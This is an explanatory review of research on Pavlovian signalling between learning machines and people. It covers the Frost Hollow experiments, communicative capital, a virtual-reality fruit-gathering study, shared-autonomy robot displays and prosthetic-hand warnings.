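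*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people tried to spot deepfakes with advice from an AI. Computational modelling indicated that their trust changed during the task, and that their willingness to accept the advice depended on how capable they expected the AI to be. This supports the idea that people revise their trust with experience, but does not show that the first few experiences count most. A direct test would give two groups partners that are equally reliable overall but make their mistakes early for one group and late for the other.

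## What fixed signals can and cannot do for communication

The Frost Hollow team describes Pavlovian signalling as a stepping stone between fixed signals and communication that both partners learn. A designer can start with a fixed signal, let a machine learn the prediction behind it, and later let the machine learn other parts of the signalling. Each step gives the receiver only a little more to cope with. It is less clear whether these steps would ever lead to fuller communication, in which both partners take account of each other.

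### What a buzz means to each partner

Four settings define what a signal means to the predicting agent: what it predicts (the cumulant), over what time (the discount), under what behaviour (the policy) and at what level the signal comes on (the threshold). For example, with the accumulation prediction in the machine version of Frost Hollow, an "on" signal means that the agent's discounted count of the windy steps ahead exceeds 2.05. If the threshold were 2.5, a perfect learner on the ten-step cycle would signal two steps before a gust instead of four, which would be too late for the receiver to reach shelter.

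These settings define what the signal is about, but they do not make it accurate. An untrained agent's signal has the same definition as a trained agent's, but it does not help predict the next gust. The signal's value to the receiver is a separate matter and depends on how much heat the receiver is carrying at the time.

Butcher and colleagues point out that the four settings need not refer to anything beyond the agent's own inputs and calculations. An agent might therefore choose them itself and create new signals without a designer. People chose all four in the experiments, so the results do not show whether an agent would choose signals that a partner could use.

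### The case for a simple partner

A receiver has less to work out when its partner is simple. The predicting agent in Frost Hollow has no strategy, and its signals keep much the same timing once its predictions settle. The receiver can be a program with a built-in response, a program that learns, or a person. Pilarski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's limited abilities may also restrict what the pair can achieve.

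A recent experiment with 62 people is consistent with this argument but doesn't settle it. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), each person herded virtual cows with one of three types of artificial partner. The partners all moved in the same way but chose their targets differently. One type followed a few simple rules, another had learned by trial and error alongside a rule-following partner, and the last had learned alongside copies of itself. People's coordination with the rule-following partner was most like coordination between two people, and their coordination with the self-trained partner was least like it. However, the rules came from studies of how people herd, so the rule-following partner was familiar as well as simple, and none of the partners sent separate signals.

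The Frost Hollow team bases its argument partly on the earlier idea of communicative capital. Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, use the term for the communication resources that a person and a machine build up by working together. Building them takes effort. For example, two people who stop a conversation to agree on a term lose some time, but save time whenever they use it. With these resources, a short signal can stand for much more than it contains, because the receiver fills in the rest from experience, though sometimes wrongly.

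Communicative capital can form only if at least one partner adapts. According to the 2017 paper, it should grow most when both partners have goals and each recognises that the other adapts and has goals. The predicting agent in Frost Hollow adapts, but it has no goals and no model of its partner. It also started afresh in every trial with the human player, so only he could have carried capital from one session to the next.

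The robot arm that learned to switch joints automatically and its users both built up communicative capital. The arm learned its user's habits, and users began moving the next joint before they heard the cue for the switch. Pilarski and colleagues report that people who understood the learning system tended to act in ways that helped it learn, and that expert users benefited more from the arm than beginners did.

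These examples make the idea plausible, but it is hard to test because the paper gives no unit for measuring capital. In *Communicative capital*, a later version of the argument, Mathewson, Parker and colleagues (2022) propose that this capital eventually lets a pair achieve more than either partner could alone. The human player's scores in Frost Hollow do not show such a gain.

### When fixed cues caused mistakes

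An earlier experiment by members of the same team made fixed signals look less promising. In *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2019), one person, a co-author, gathered fruit on a small floating platform. The fruit were six coloured balls that changed hue as they ripened, and the player gained or lost points depending on when they picked each one. The link between colour and value changed with every trial, so the player had to relearn it each time. During regular dark periods of about 20 seconds, the player could see the shapes of the fruit but not their colours.

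A machine helper could still see the colours, but it had to learn from the player what each one was worth. To teach it, the player touched a fruit with the left-hand controller, which used up the fruit without earning any points. This is a small example of what a person gives up to build communicative capital.

The player completed three blocks, each with three trials of 180 seconds. The first block had no helper. In the second, the helper followed a fixed rule and played a fruit's own sound whenever it estimated that the fruit was worth more than zero. In the third, the helper learned by trial and error when to play the sound. It gave cues at a certain estimated value more often if they led the player to gain points, and less often if they led to losses.

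With either helper, the player gathered more in the dark but also made more mistakes, especially at night and with fruit in less familiar positions. When the team left out all the losses, the totals suggested that the helper with learned cues could become useful once both partners had learned enough. The team concluded that adding cues gradually, as this helper did, was probably better than a strictly fixed rule. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one person who spent nine minutes in each condition, and the learned cues always came last, when the player was most practised.

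The fruit study also conflicts with Frost Hollow less than it seems to. The 2022 papers cite it as an early example of Pavlovian signalling, but its helper estimated a fruit's current value, not its value when the player would reach it. A cue could be right when it sounded and wrong by the time the player acted. In Frost Hollow the prediction is about the future, and the team chose the threshold to give the player time to walk to shelter.

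The player in the fruit study also had to learn six sounds while teaching the helper. The Frost Hollow player received a single buzz, whose meaning he already knew, from an agent that learned from the wind without his help. Picking the wrong fruit lost points, whereas leaving the sunbeam too early only meant less time in the warmth.

A fixed rule may work well when the designer can calculate in advance how much notice the receiver needs. Learned cues may be worth the extra difficulty when the notice needed depends on how the receiver responds. To test this directly, researchers could add an agent with learned cues to Frost Hollow and vary whether people work with it before or after the fixed-rule agent.

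### Coordination in one direction

In Frost Hollow, the predicting agent receives no information about its partner, so it buzzes before a gust even if the player is already among the trees. The player has to do all the coordinating. In the fruit study, Pilarski and colleagues describe joint action as agents adapting both their behaviour and their understanding of each other to pursue shared goals. Frost Hollow only partly fits that description, because only the player can adapt to its partner.

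The team cites a 2013 theory of joint action by Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, in which signalling is an intentional strategy. People use it alongside more automatic processes such as prediction and imitation, especially when their actions would otherwise be ambiguous. Someone who exaggerates a movement, for instance, accepts extra effort in return for being understood. The predicting agent makes no such trade-off, because it signals whenever its prediction crosses the threshold. The helper with learned cues in the fruit study came closer, since it gave a kind of cue less often after it had led to losses.

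Thom Scott-Phillips sets a higher standard in his 2014 book *Speaking Our Minds*, which describes human communication as "ostensive-inferential". The speaker shows an intention to communicate, and the listener works out what the speaker means. Someone who calls out "step" while helping to carry a table wants their partner to know about the step and to recognise the call as a warning. A buzz in Frost Hollow has no such intention behind it. The player did draw conclusions from the buzz about the wind and the agent's clock, much as a sailor uses a barometer to judge the weather.

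The team hopes Pavlovian signalling can be a step towards this richer kind of communication, and suggests giving the predicting agent information about the receiver as well as the environment. The agent could then, for example, stay silent when the player was already safe. But if it began to predict the player's losses instead of the wind, its successful warnings would remove the examples it learns from, as happened with Parker's robot arm.

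Better information would not give the agent an intention to be understood, either. To have that intention, the agent would need some model of what the receiver knows and how the receiver will interpret a signal. Many useful warnings, such as a smoke alarm, work well without such a model. The model matters more when a signal could mean several things, or when the right moment to interrupt depends on what the receiver is doing.

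### Longer signals and changing thresholds

A more modest extension lets the signal take more than two values. Pilarski and colleagues tried signals with one, three and five elements. A preset code converted predictions into a pattern with one element on at a time. Machine receivers seemed to learn more slowly with the longer signals but reached higher final scores. The team calls these results anecdotal.

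If each signal stands for a different level of prediction, the receiver can tell a distant gust from a close one and spend more time in the sunbeam. But it also has more situations to learn about. With five possible signals instead of two, its table of estimates would be two and a half times as large.

The team also suggests letting the threshold adapt during use, which could help when partners move at different speeds. For example, giving a slower walker an extra half second of warning in the virtual-reality version would require lowering the threshold from 10 to about 5.3.

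The threshold is part of the signal's meaning, though, so changing it makes some of the receiver's experience out of date. An occasional adjustment might cause little trouble, but if the threshold moved constantly, each partner would be trying to learn from the other's changing behaviour, a difficulty that a fixed rule avoids.

### Machines that learn from people and signal back

Research on two-way learning between people and machines has grown quickly. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 and found that more than half were from the previous four years. They also found that researchers use terms such as "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare.

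A fixed signal can form part of a two-way exchange, as in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024). The study used a robot arm that tries to infer which object a person wants from their joystick movements, then helps them move towards it. In some conditions, a screen showed the probability the robot assigned to each possible goal. In an online study with 25 people and a laboratory study with 10, participants gave the robot less input when they could see these probabilities.

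The researchers then changed how the robot interpreted the joystick. Their model assumes that people choose the movement with the lowest cost, *Q*:

$$Q(s,a,\theta)=d(s+a,\theta)-d(s,\theta)+b(\theta)\lVert a\rVert$$

Here *s* is the robot's position, *a* is the person's input, θ is a possible goal and *d* is the distance to it. The last term is the person's effort, multiplied by *b*(θ), the probability the robot has displayed for that goal. Without a display, the effort has full weight.

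If someone wants the fork but the screen shows only a 10% probability for it, the model assumes that correcting the robot takes little effort and predicts that the person will push the joystick. A push is therefore stronger evidence for goals the robot had rated unlikely. When the person lets go of the joystick, the robot gradually takes more control.

Twelve people tested this version on three kitchen tasks. They needed fewer inputs on every task than with the standard methods, and they rated the robot as easier to control and better at predicting their goals. The study was small, and ten of the participants had used robots before, but it suggests a practical next step for Pavlovian signalling. The robot's display follows a fixed rule, as the buzz in Frost Hollow does, but the robot also learns from how the person responds, which makes the exchange two-way.

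But a simple sensor can work better than a learned signal. In Parker's experiment with the simulated prosthetic hand, the direct warning sounded when the load on the hand's motor crossed a threshold, and the predictive warning sounded when a learned prediction of that load crossed the same threshold. The direct warnings reduced the number of crushed cups much more, and the people who received them worked faster. Parker had expected the two to be about equally effective, because the extra notice from the predictions would make up for missed warnings early on.

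Even so, people with the learned warnings noticed them improving and tended to speak well of the change. People in both groups also used the warnings to learn how hard they could squeeze, and tried to stop before the sound came on. Parker therefore suggests that a device should change what its signals are about as its user learns. A beginner might benefit most from feedback about their own muscle signals. Once they had mastered the hand, that feedback could become annoying, and they might prefer feedback about pressure on the object. Such a device would be changing what it predicts, so its user would need a way to know that the same sound now meant something else.
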